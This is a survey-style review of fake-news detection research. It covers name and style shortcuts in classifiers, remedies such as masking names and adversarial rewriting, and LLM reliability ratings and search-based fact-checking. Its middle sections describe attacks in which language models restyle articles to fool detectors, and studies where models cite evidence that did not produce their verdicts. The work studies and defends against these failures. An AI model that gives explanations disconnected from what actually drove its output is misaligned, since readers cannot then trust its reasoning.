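A detector that learned from the earlier posts to treat Trump's name as a sign of real news, and used nothing else, would have been wrong about two thirds of the 2018 posts that named him. The overall share of fake posts fell from 25% to 20%, so a general rise in fakes can't explain the change. Some of the early figures come from very few posts, though. The 3% for Trump is one post out of 29. Zhu and colleagues also chose the names as typical cases, so the table shows that a name's link to a label can flip, but not how often that happens.

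American fact-checks show a similar turnover. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, ranked the names in 23,786 statements PolitiFact checked and compared the rankings between periods. The similarity score runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical) and gives most weight to the top entries. Between 2010–2014 and 2020–2024, the score was 0.23 for false statements and 0.24 for accurate ones. Rankings of categories such as person, organisation and percentage changed much less, with a similarity of 0.81 over the same interval. Schlicht did not train a detector, and some of the turnover reflects PolitiFact's move from checking politicians to checking social media posts.

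### Learning the names separately

Zhu and colleagues address this by training a second model that takes only the names as input. This second model learns the links between names and labels so that the detector is less likely to learn them.

1. A program finds the names of people, places and organisations in each post.
2. The names-only model receives just those names and produces a total, *n*. The detector receives the whole post, names included, and produces its own total, *t*.
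3. During training, the program combines the totals into one probability that the post is fake: *p* = σ(α*t* + (1 − α)*n*). Here σ is the logistic formula, and α sets how much the detector counts. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 and found that 0.8 worked best.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the penalty on *p*, plus 0.2 times the penalty on the names-only model's own output. The second penalty makes sure that the names-only model really does learn which names go with which label.
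5. When the system is in use, the names-only model is gone, and the output is σ(*t*).

To see why this helps, suppose the names-only model already gives posts about Trump a total of −3.5, which corresponds to a 3% probability of being fake. The detector hasn't learned anything yet, so its total is 0 and it would output 0.5 on its own. The combined total is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3.5) = −0.7, so *p* is 0.33.

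Each training step changes the detector in proportion to the gap between *p* and the label, which is 0 for real and 1 for fake. For a real post about Trump, the gap is now 0.33 instead of 0.5, so the step links his name to "real" less strongly. For a fake post about him, the gap is 0.67 instead of 0.5, so the step adds more weight to whatever else in the post points to "fake". But the detector still receives the names, so the method weakens their influence without removing it.

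The gains are modest. On the 2018 posts, BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.7601 to 0.7714. Across five detectors, it rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop's celebrity news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GossipCop gained less because its articles are about five times as long, which gives a detector more information besides names. They also cite an earlier experiment in which detectors' performance fell by about 10% when researchers split the data by date instead of at random. If the drop on their data is similar, the remedy recovers only a small part of it.

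The names-only model may not account for all of the improvement, either. During training, the researchers also randomly deleted or masked some words and names, which by itself can stop a detector from depending on any one of them. They don't report results that separate the effects of the two techniques.

They tested the remedy on ten months of posts from a working system, with 774 fakes among 31,751 posts. The F1 score for fake posts rose by 1.12% to 6.45% of its previous value for all five detectors, although one detector's overall accuracy fell slightly. Business rules prevented them from publishing the actual scores, so the detectors may still be poor even after the improvement.

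### Taking the names out

A more drastic remedy is to hide names from the detector. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, tested five ways to do this with BERT. The simplest deletes every name. Another replaces each name with its type, such as "person" or "location". The other three replace people's names with the office or occupation listed for them in Wikidata, a public database, and then keep, delete or replace the remaining names. For example, "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 can both become "President of the United States".

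The researchers used four collections, including MultiFC (fact-checked headlines from 2007 to 2015), Celebrity (gossip from 2016 and 2017) and Constraint (posts about COVID-19 from 2020). The table gives BERT's accuracy in some of their tests.

| Test | Names left in | All names deleted | People replaced by office |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC, random split | 0.681 | 0.656 | 0.675 |
| Celebrity, random split | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
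| MultiFC, trained on 2012–2015 and tested on 2016–2018 | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.664 |
| Trained on MultiFC, tested on Constraint | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| Trained on Celebrity, tested on Constraint | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.724 |
| Trained on MultiFC, tested on Celebrity | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

Hiding names usually lowered scores by a few points on a random split, where the old links between names and labels still held. On later headlines from MultiFC, it raised them by a few points. The best method, which replaced people with their offices and deleted all other names, reached 0.671. The MultiFC test is the most informative because it changes the dates and little else. Results varied far more when the researchers tested on a different collection. Replacing people with their offices beat leaving the names in for nine of the twelve pairs of collections, but never when the test collection was Celebrity.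 An actor's occupation probably says little about whether a rumour about the actor is true.

Wikidata also supplied some odd offices. In a 2020 post about "PM Modi", the name became "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office Narendra Modi left in 2014. In the articles about the 2016 US election, the second most common label was "Attorney General of Arkansas", presumably for Bill Clinton, who held that office in the 1970s.

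Replacing names with general labels creates a more basic problem, because a claim's truth often depends on the names. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" is true, and "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" is false. Replacing Obama's name with his office and both places with "location" makes the two sentences identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. A text classifier might not have been able to identify the true one even with the names, but a system that looked up evidence would need them.

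Hiding names does not make a detector check whether a story is true. Murayama and colleagues think that a model can focus on style when names are hidden. Zhu and colleagues count writing style and emotion among the signals that carry over better to new events. These signals may carry over better as long as people who write fake news keep writing in the same way. But both remedies make the detector depend more on features that those writers can easily change.

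### The same claims in another style

Schuster and colleagues reported in 2019 that their neural detector was 71% accurate on machine-written answers, but some of that accuracy came from answer length. The false answers tended to be longer, and a simple classifier given only the length was right 56% of the time. On answers of up to ten words, the neural detector's accuracy fell to 62%. A volunteer who read the same texts had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while another who could look things up reached 0.84. The comparison is tentative because each condition had only one person, but it suggests that using evidence is more promising than improving style analysis.

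Schuster and colleagues had a model add or alter a few statements. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), Wu, Guo and Hooi had GPT-3.5 restyle entire articles. They trained detectors on ordinary articles, then tested them on fake articles rewritten in the style of CNN and real ones rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

All 13 detectors they tested got worse. They also built a detector called SheepDog on top of RoBERTa. The table compares the macro F1 scores of RoBERTa and SheepDog, as percentages. LUN, the third collection, contains reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda, and its test articles come from publishers that aren't in the training data.

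| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, rewritten | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 76.17 | 88.39 | 80.99 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 71.00 | 75.75 | 74.45 |
| LUN | 82.12 | 52.47 | 93.04 | 85.63 |

The drop in RoBERTa's score ranged from 3 points on GossipCop to almost 30 on LUN. Wu and colleagues think detectors trained on LUN depend more on style because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style. Detectors trained on GossipCop may have relied more on celebrity names, which stay the same when the style changes.

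This attack is harsher than a forger's would be, because someone spreading false stories has a reason to make them sound like CNN but not to make CNN's stories sound like the *Enquirer*. The researchers changed both, which reversed the usual link between style and label instead of just weakening it.

SheepDog's training starts with a language model that writes two versions of each training article, one sober and one sensational or emotional. The program then adds up three penalties. The first is the usual penalty for a wrong label on the original article. The second grows with the distance between the detector's probabilities for the original and for the two rewrites. If the detector gives a fake article a 0.9 probability of being fake but gives the sober version only 0.3, training will push the two outputs together. The third is for failing to predict which faults a language model found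 in the article, from a list that includes "lack of credible sources".

Nearly all of SheepDog's benefit comes from the rewrites. Without them, its score on the rewritten LUN articles was 53.27, barely above RoBERTa's. The score was still 84.83 when the list of faults was removed instead.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the test rewrites, so SheepDog might have adapted only to GPT-3.5's prose. But when Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites instead, SheepDog scored 80.82, 74.04 and 81.87 on the attacked articles, so most of the gain remained. SheepDog does seem to resist changes of style, but only partly, since the attack still lowered its scores on PolitiFact and LUN by more than 7 points.

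A detector can also be consistent across writing styles without being accurate about facts. The second penalty trains the detector to ignore tone but gives it no new way to check whether a claim is true. On the original PolitiFact and GossipCop articles, SheepDog scored less than 2 points higher than RoBERTa.

### Reversing the cue

Wan and colleagues used reversal in a much larger test, with seven detectors and 16 collections. Two detectors were general language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, which the researchers prompted for a verdict without any training on labelled news. Two others used BERT and DeBERTa, a related transformer, to turn each text into numbers, and only a small classifier was trained on those numbers. The last three were designed to resist misleading cues. Fourteen of the collections already existed, and the researchers made the other two from question-answering datasets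 by turning each question and answer into a plain sentence, using wrong answers for the false sentences. On these two, where style gives few clues, the detectors did only slightly better than guessing even in a standard test.

In the first part of the study, the researchers looked for shortcuts already in the data. They categorised every text by sentiment, style, topic or perplexity, and chose training and test items so that a given cue was paired with one label in training and the other in testing. For comparison, they trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

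The results varied widely. DeBERTa's accuracy on PHEME fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when sentiment was the cue, but its accuracy on another collection rose from 63.0% to 92.6% when style was the cue. Some detectors scored the same either way. A natural cue can matter in one collection but not in another. Choosing items by their cue can also make a test set easier for unrelated reasons.

In the second part, the researchers had more control because they used Llama 3 to rewrite the texts and add a cue, for example by making one cheerful and one gloomy version of each. They again reversed the link between cue and label in the test items. For the condition labelled "general rewriting" in the table, Llama 3 had no particular attribute to add, and the cue was whatever pattern its rewriting left in the text. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the 16 collections.

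| Detector | Standard test | General rewriting | Sentiment | Word choice | Author's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 80.2 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 6.4 | 74.6 |
| BERT | 78.1 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 73.4 |
| CATCH, designed to resist cues | 78.2 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.5 |

DeBERTa's accuracy of 11.2% is far below the roughly 50% that a detector would get by guessing on balanced data. To score that low, it must be using information that predicts the label well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing all of its outputs would make it 88.8% accurate on the same test. A detector that followed the cue perfectly would score 0%.

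These figures therefore describe a worst case, in which the link between cue and label holds throughout training and then reverses completely. They don't mean that a DeBERTa detector would be wrong about nearly nine posts in ten on a real platform, where most cues would probably keep some of their old connection to the labels. When Wan and colleagues made the cue agree with the label for more of the items in one collection, DeBERTa's accuracy rose towards 100%. As a rough illustration, suppose a detector is always right when the cue agrees with the label and 11% accurate when it doesn't. If the cue agreed for nine posts in ten, overall accuracy would be about 91%. Its users would be satisfied, even though it would misclassify most of the posts that broke the pattern.

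Several other results suggest that the detectors had learned the cue. Llama 3 was bad at imitating writers of a given age, and human judges could hardly tell the intended age. When age was the cue, DeBERTa lost less than 6 points, which suggests that rewriting alone does little damage. Detectors also performed about as well as usual when the researchers trained and tested them on rewritten texts without linking the cue to the label.

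The sentiment test gives the most direct evidence of shortcut learning. After training on news in which sentiment predicted the label, DeBERTa improved by up to 26.7% on two ordinary sentiment tasks. The training had produced something closer to a sentiment classifier than a misinformation detector. The model's confidence also rose as its accuracy fell.

### Whether prompted models are robust

Wan and colleagues call the prompted models robust because their scores hardly moved. Llama 3 went from 58.8% to 54.8% under general rewriting. But it started less than 9 points above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. More importantly, nobody had trained it on the data that linked the cue to the labels, so reversing that link couldn't mislead it. The test fairly measures what detectors pick up from a misleading training set, but not what a general language model already associates with fake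 news.

The earlier attack by Wu and colleagues comes closer to revealing that, because tabloid style has a reputation outside any one dataset. Their most widely quoted result, a fall in F1 of up to 38 points, comes from a prompted Llama 2, not a trained detector. On GossipCop, its macro F1 dropped from 53.54% to 25.79%. Because the test set was balanced, a score that low means the model was wrong more than half the time. It apparently already associated sensational writing with falsehood.

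Singh (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found much the same with three small open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Under the strongest style attack, they did worse than random guessing but remained just as confident. Nearly all the damage came from sensational or emotional rewrites rather than sober ones. This makes a forger who imitates CNN less of a worry, but people who report true events in an excited tone risk being misjudged. Larger models may react less to rewriting. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 called one of 50 real celebrity stories fake, and two after the stories were rewritten in the style of hard news.

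### Rewriting as a remedy

A language model that can add a cue may also be able to remove one. Wan and colleagues had a model rewrite every text, both before training and before the detector classified it. They tested three versions, in which the model paraphrased the text, summarised it, or made the relevant attribute neutral, for instance by replacing a gloomy sentiment with a neutral one. The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy in the reversed tests, as a percentage.

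| Cue added | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |

Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838.4%. That figure is for a detector other than DeBERTa, and it is so large because accuracy started very low, rising from 6.8% to 63.9% when word choice was the cue. DeBERTa's best result under general rewriting, 36.2%, is still below chance, so much of the cue must have survived the rewriting. Applying two rewrites in turn helped further. In one collection, a neutral rewrite followed by a summary raised accuracy in the sentiment test from 44.8% to 69.2%.

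DeBERTa lost between 2 and 5 points in the last row, where there was almost no cue to remove. As the researchers suggest, this is probably because rewriting sometimes changes whether a text is true. For example, a summary can leave out the one false detail in an otherwise accurate article. The method also requires a language model to process every post that the detector checks, whereas SheepDog needs one only during training.

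No single version was best against every cue, and a developer won't know in advance which cue a forger will change. *MANTIS* (2026) addresses this by changing news along several dimensions and training the detector on each original together with the altered version it handles worst. Like SheepDog, it adds no rewriting step when the detector is in use. Related methods include AdStyle (Park and colleagues, 2025) for style and AdSent (Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) for sentiment. All of these methods can protect a detector only against the kinds of change their developers thought to include.

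Other researchers keep the text as it is and add features they hope will be more stable than words. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, did this for propaganda about the war in Ukraine. RoBERTa had been 99.7% accurate on their English articles, so they suspected it would not transfer to other data. They built a small model that combined a numerical summary of each article's words with its genre, its topic and counts of persuasion techniques such as loaded language and repetition. They tested it on a random split and on articles from new sources, from outlets with different politics and from outlets with different credibility ratings.

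On new sources, the model with the extra features was 79.45% accurate, compared with 20.54% for a model given only the words. A program that called every test article propaganda would also score 79.45%, and one that called none of them propaganda would score 20.54%. The words-only model seems to have done one or the other in all four tests, including the random split, and the model with extra features did not exceed 79.45% in any of them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the extra features helped with unfamiliar sources, since the words-only model had apparently not learned to separate the two classes.

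## Whether evidence search and large language models solve the problem

Hiding names or restyling the training articles can change which cues a detector uses, but a detector that receives only the text still has nothing to check it against. An evidence-based detector does, and it comes closest to what many users seem to expect. For the headline "Mayor ADMITS city never tested the water", it would work in four steps:

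1. It extracts the claims. There are two here: that the city never tested the water, and that the mayor said so.
2. It searches for documents about each claim, such as council minutes, laboratory reports and local news.
3. It compares each document with the claim and decides whether the document supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. It combines these findings into a verdict, often with an explanation and links.

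A system can output the right verdict without doing the third step. It may have relied on a cue in the search results, or its model may have learned the answer during training. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the evidence determined the verdicts, or whether the explanations describe how the system reached them.

### Detectors that do as well without the claim

*Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) tested whether detectors compare claims with evidence by having them judge whether a claim was true from ten search results, without seeing the claim. A person given this task could do little more than guess. A detector that compares claims with evidence should perform best when it has both.

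The researchers used 13,581 claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale and 5,069 that Snopes had rated on a five-point scale. They searched Google for each claim and kept the snippets from the top ten results, leaving out the fact-checking site that had supplied the claim. They then trained a random forest on word counts, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and BERT, giving each model the claim alone, the snippets alone, or both. The table gives macro F1. Random guessing would score about 0.16 on either collection.

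| Model and collection | Claim only | Snippets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snopes | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Random forest, PolitiFact | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM, Snopes | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| LSTM, PolitiFact | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT, Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| BERT, PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

Adding the claim to the snippets improved the score in only one of the six cases, by 0.005. BERT scored highest on both collections when it was given only the snippets.

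Including the claim did raise overall accuracy on Snopes, by 2.5 to 4.6 points. BERT's gain came from calling more claims false. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 65% to 75%, while its accuracy on true ones fell from 56% to 38%. Whatever input they received, none of the models was as accurate on Snopes as a program that calls every claim false, which would be right 64% of the time.

The experiment shows that the snippets contain a clue to the label, but it is less clear about what the models do with both the claim and the snippets. Removing the snippets from the BERT version that had both hardly changed its score, so it apparently relied mostly on the claim's wording. The random forest could not have compared the two, because it received one list of word counts that didn't record which words came from the claim. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models using both inputs are "inherently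 not learning to reason". That is a fair description of these three models, but the experiment can't establish that it applies to other designs.

### How search results give away the label

The clue probably comes from differences between the search results for true and false claims. If the story about the water is false, the results may include articles that debunk it, with words such as "hoax" and "rumour". If it is true, the results may be ordinary reports of council meetings. A model can learn these words like any other cues. The researchers had removed the site that supplied the claim, but the results for a Snopes claim may still have included other fact-checkers' articles. The researchers did not measure which features of the snippets revealed the label.

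Relying on a debunking article can be reasonable, since an article that calls a rumour a hoax is good evidence that the rumour is false. But the method fails when nobody has published a verdict yet, which is when a platform most needs a detector. It also fails when someone reverses the claim. A search for "The city tested its water" may bring up the same pages as a search for "The city never tested its water", and a detector that ignores the claim would then have to give both the same label. Hansen and colleagues make this point with "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat".

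Another paper called *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Kelk, Basseri and colleagues, 2022) uses the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear to illustrate the problem. A search returns respectable pages, which look fine to anyone who doesn't know the claim.

They suspected the clue was an emotional or sensational style in the snippets. To test this, they altered the text in several ways, retrained BERT each time, and checked whether the claim had started to matter. The table shows some results in macro F1. The snippets-only scores are calculated from the differences they report.

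| What the model received | Snopes, snippets only | Snopes, both | PolitiFact, snippets only | PolitiFact, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.282 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.294 | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.285 |
| Very common words removed | 0.261 | 0.304 | 0.326 | 0.303 |
| Text plus a measure of its emotional intensity | 0.306 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.318 |

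With each of the three changes, the model did better on Snopes with the claim than without it, but on PolitiFact it still did better without the claim. Kelk and colleagues see this as proof that detectors had been relying on style, but the evidence is mixed even on Snopes. The best score there came from giving the model more information about emotion, which would not obviously make it rely less on style. Removing common words made the claim look useful partly because it made the snippets-only model worse.

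The scores are also very low. The researchers write that they merged the ratings into true, mixed and false. With three labels, random guessing would score about 0.28 on Snopes and 0.32 on PolitiFact, so most of these models had learned very little, unless the scores refer to the original, finer ratings. It remains plausible that style reveals the label, but this experiment only weakly supports that idea.

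### Asking a language model to rate a news outlet

A user can also ask a large language model for a verdict without training it on labelled news. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the reliability of 2,286 English-language news outlets from the text of their homepages. The models, all since overtaken by newer ones, were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.

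The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and ownership. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. All six models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. NewsGuard rates outlets rather than individual articles, so even perfect agreement would not show that a model can tell a true article from a false one.

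Each model also had to list keywords for every outlet. The words that the models listed as decisive for unreliable outlets often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable outlets, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often listed "local news". *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, prints the prompt, which contains instructions to give "a list of keywords to justify your reasoning" and words from the page that were "determinant". The keywords are therefore the models' own explanations of their ratings, which are a different kind of evidence from the weights in a linear classifier. A model that had recognised an outlet by its name would still have had to list keywords, and might well have chosen the most politically charged words on the page. To find out whether "deep state" affected a rating, the researchers would have had to remove it and run the model again.

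A simpler test, in which the researchers gave the models only an outlet's web address, gives better evidence. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models could therefore do most of the task without reading the homepage, presumably because their training data contained information about the outlets or because some addresses are revealing in themselves. This resembles the source shortcut in trained classifiers, although here the task was to rate the outlet itself.

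Loru and colleagues then compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 people. Both chose and ranked five criteria, looked at each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both could assess, Gemini identified all the unreliable ones but also rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both usually ranked factual accuracy first. The researchers suggest that people's idea of accuracy was probably based on comprehension and reasoning, whereas the model relied on associations between words. The experiment can't support that contrast because it did not observe how either arrived at its ranking. Neither had outside documents to check the facts against.

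The paper is mostly careful, concluding that the models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors". One of the researchers was much blunter in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The web-address test is consistent with the paper's conclusion, but none of the experiments establishes the researcher's stronger claim.

### True stories about celebrities

A language model can also judge individual articles without any search. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai tested how often four models call true articles fake. All the articles came from GossipCop and had the label "real". DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted them by genre, and two people checked a sample and agreed with 93% of its classifications. This left 1,421 articles of celebrity gossip and 379 of hard news, on subjects such as crime and politics.

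| Model | True entertainment articles called fake | True hard news called fake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few of these errors and showed no significant gap between the genres, so not every language model is biased against celebrity news. The two models that were biased had not been trained on GossipCop's labels for the test, so the bias most likely came from their general training. Many of the articles concern events from years before these models appeared, such as Prince Harry's wedding in 2018, so the models' training data may have included relevant information about stories they still rejected.

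The gap doesn't seem to come mainly from tone. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek labeled the same number fake as before, and GPT-5.2 labeled more. But the rewrites were also about 40% shorter, so the test changed more than the style.

Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 false alarms. It didn't make DeepSeek noticeably worse at catching fakes, but DeepSeek caught only about half of the fake entertainment articles with or without this instruction. A similar prompt hardly helped GPT-5.2.

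DeepSeek's verdicts were also inconsistent. Lai reran the 249 true entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake, with the same prompt and with randomness set to its minimum, and DeepSeek called 94 of them (38%) real. The share of changed verdicts would probably be lower across all the articles, because Lai reran only the ones DeepSeek had got wrong, where any change had to be a correction.

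### Language models with search

The case for language models is much stronger when they can search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, including statements on American drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With search, two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were right 92.4% and 95.4% of the time. These figures exclude questions that a model declined to answer, and the score without search comes from a different model, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search exactly. No text classifier could answer these questions, because a question about a new value doesn't contain the value.

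*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions whose answers keep changing, drawn from three existing collections. The questions in the hardest collection, SealQA, were revised repeatedly until leading models consistently failed on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, with search | SealQA, with search |
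|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 25.0 |

Search improved the scores of all 13 models in the study, and it raised the scores of most of the leading ones by more than 20 points. Even with search, the best model answered three in ten questions wrong. The models had to answer questions rather than rate claims as true or false, so the scores don't directly measure accuracy at fact-checking. Newer models may do better.

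To find out why the two best models failed, the researchers gave them the same questions with only the documents that contained the answer. If a model succeeded, they added the other search results back. If it then failed, those results must have misled it. Misleading search results were the main cause of failure. A model might find the page it needed but rely on an outdated one, or on a newer one about a slightly different question.

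That is a real weakness, but it differs from a keyword detector's. The answer changed when the documents changed, so the model was using the documents but choosing badly between them. An evidence-based system can also learn a shortcut for making this choice. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones. A system could do well on those benchmarks by always relying on the newest document, but it would then fail when that document was wrong or irrelevant.

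Search also can't help when the sources are mistaken. NewsGuard describes a false story from June 2025 that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site with a perfect NewsGuard score carried the story, which filled the search results, and chatbots repeated it as fact. A system that correctly compared the claim with those articles would have found support for it and wrongly judged it true.

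### Right answers that don't depend on the evidence

Claims newer than a model's training data can test whether it uses evidence, but some of them are about older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims published in the last quarter of 2025 and found that models could settle some of them from their training, because the claims concerned historical events or established policies. For example, a model doesn't need to search to reject a new post that gives the wrong year for the moon landing. The claim that Chelsea won the Club World Cup in July 2025, an example from *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), is a better test for a model whose training ended before the match.

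Researchers can also test whether a model depends on evidence by removing it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim with a set of numbered sentences and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information".

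The table shows results on FEVER, a collection of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The other columns, calculated from the published scores, show how often the model still gave the original correct label after the evidence it had cited was removed. A lower figure in these columns means the model depended more on the evidence.

| Model | All evidence present | After one deletion | After four deletions |
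|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned in the usual way | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with evidence deleted | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The two fine-tuned versions are almost equally accurate, but one seems to depend completely on the cited sentences and the other hardly at all. Anyone who looked only at the first column would think they used evidence equally well.

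Missed evidence may partly explain the persistence, since a model that cited one good sentence and left another in place should keep its verdict after the first deletion. Llama 3.1 8B missed about 30% of the relevant sentences before fine-tuning. The usual fine-tuning also included no cases where "not enough information" was correct, so the model wasn't trained to switch to that answer. But if it had only been guessing instead of abstaining, it wouldn't have been right 86% of the time after four deletions. It must have been using knowledge from its training, leftover sentences, or cues in how people had worded the claims. Deng and colleagues emphasise knowledge from training, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the three.

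To remedy this, the researchers show the model each training claim twice, first with the evidence and then without it. The correct output is the verdict with its supporting sentences the first time and "not enough information" the second. These examples make the shortcut produce errors during training, as real headlines that contain "video" do. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the usual fine-tuning on three of the four collections, but fell from 84% to 75% on claims about climate change. The researchers tried this on only two small models, and the others they tested were small or fairly old, so the leading models of 2026 may depend on evidence more or less than these did.

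The deletions also reveal problems with the reasons models give. In one example, Llama correctly found that a sentence supported the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". Without that sentence, the model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence as evidence, which can't have been the basis for the verdict.

Lai's study contains a weaker hint of the same mismatch. In a sample of 85 true entertainment stories that models had called fake, the models' one-sentence explanations most often said that claims about private life couldn't be verified. If that had been the real obstacle, a reminder that celebrity news can often be verified through public records and official statements should have helped, but it didn't reliably help in a small pilot test.

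A link to a source can be useful even when it doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. For example, if a model checking a claim about a city's water links to a laboratory report, a reader can open the report and see whether the city tested the water. The reader can't check this from an explanation that only describes the model's reasoning.

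## How to find out what a detector relies on

Deng and colleagues tested whether models depended on evidence by deleting sentences and rerunning the models. The same approach works on a detector that takes only a headline. A tester changes only one thing in the headline and checks whether the output changes. The tester doesn't need access to the detector's weights or training data.

### Paired edits

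In this example, the Senate did pass its budget, so the headline "Video: Senate passes budget" is true. One edit changes the verb and makes the headline false. Another replaces "Video", the cue for "fake", with a cue for "real" and keeps the headline true. The table gives the invented three-word classifier's probability of "fake" for each combination of these edits.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
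| With "video" | "Video: Senate passes budget": 0.91 | "Video: Senate rejects budget": 0.91 |
| With "says" | "Senate passes budget, clerk says": 0.05 | "Senate rejects budget, clerk says": 0.05 |

The score moves from 0.91 to 0.05 when the cue word changes, but stays the same when only the headline's truth changes. The classifier gets two of the four headlines right, the false one with "video" and the true one with "says". Someone who tested only those two would think it was perfect.

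Either edit can change the output or leave it alone, which gives four patterns:

| Truth changed, cue kept | Cue changed, truth kept | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays | Output changes | The detector follows the cue and ignores the altered fact |
| Output changes correctly | Output stays | On this pair, it behaves as a detector that assesses veracity would |
| Output changes correctly | Output changes | It uses both, or the second edit changed more than the cue |
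| Output stays | Output stays | It uses neither, and may follow some other cue or give nearly everything the same label |

Scores are more informative than labels here, because a score can fall from 0.91 to 0.60 without crossing the threshold.

A score can also change in the right direction for the wrong reason. Suppose the classifier had learned that "rejects" is twice as common in fake headlines as in real ones. The odds that "Video: Senate rejects budget" is fake would double to 20 to 1, and its score would rise correctly to 0.95, even though the classifier has no information about the vote. A tester can expose this with a vote that went the other way. If the House rejected its budget, "House rejects budget" is true, but the classifier would wrongly give it a higher score than "House passes budget".

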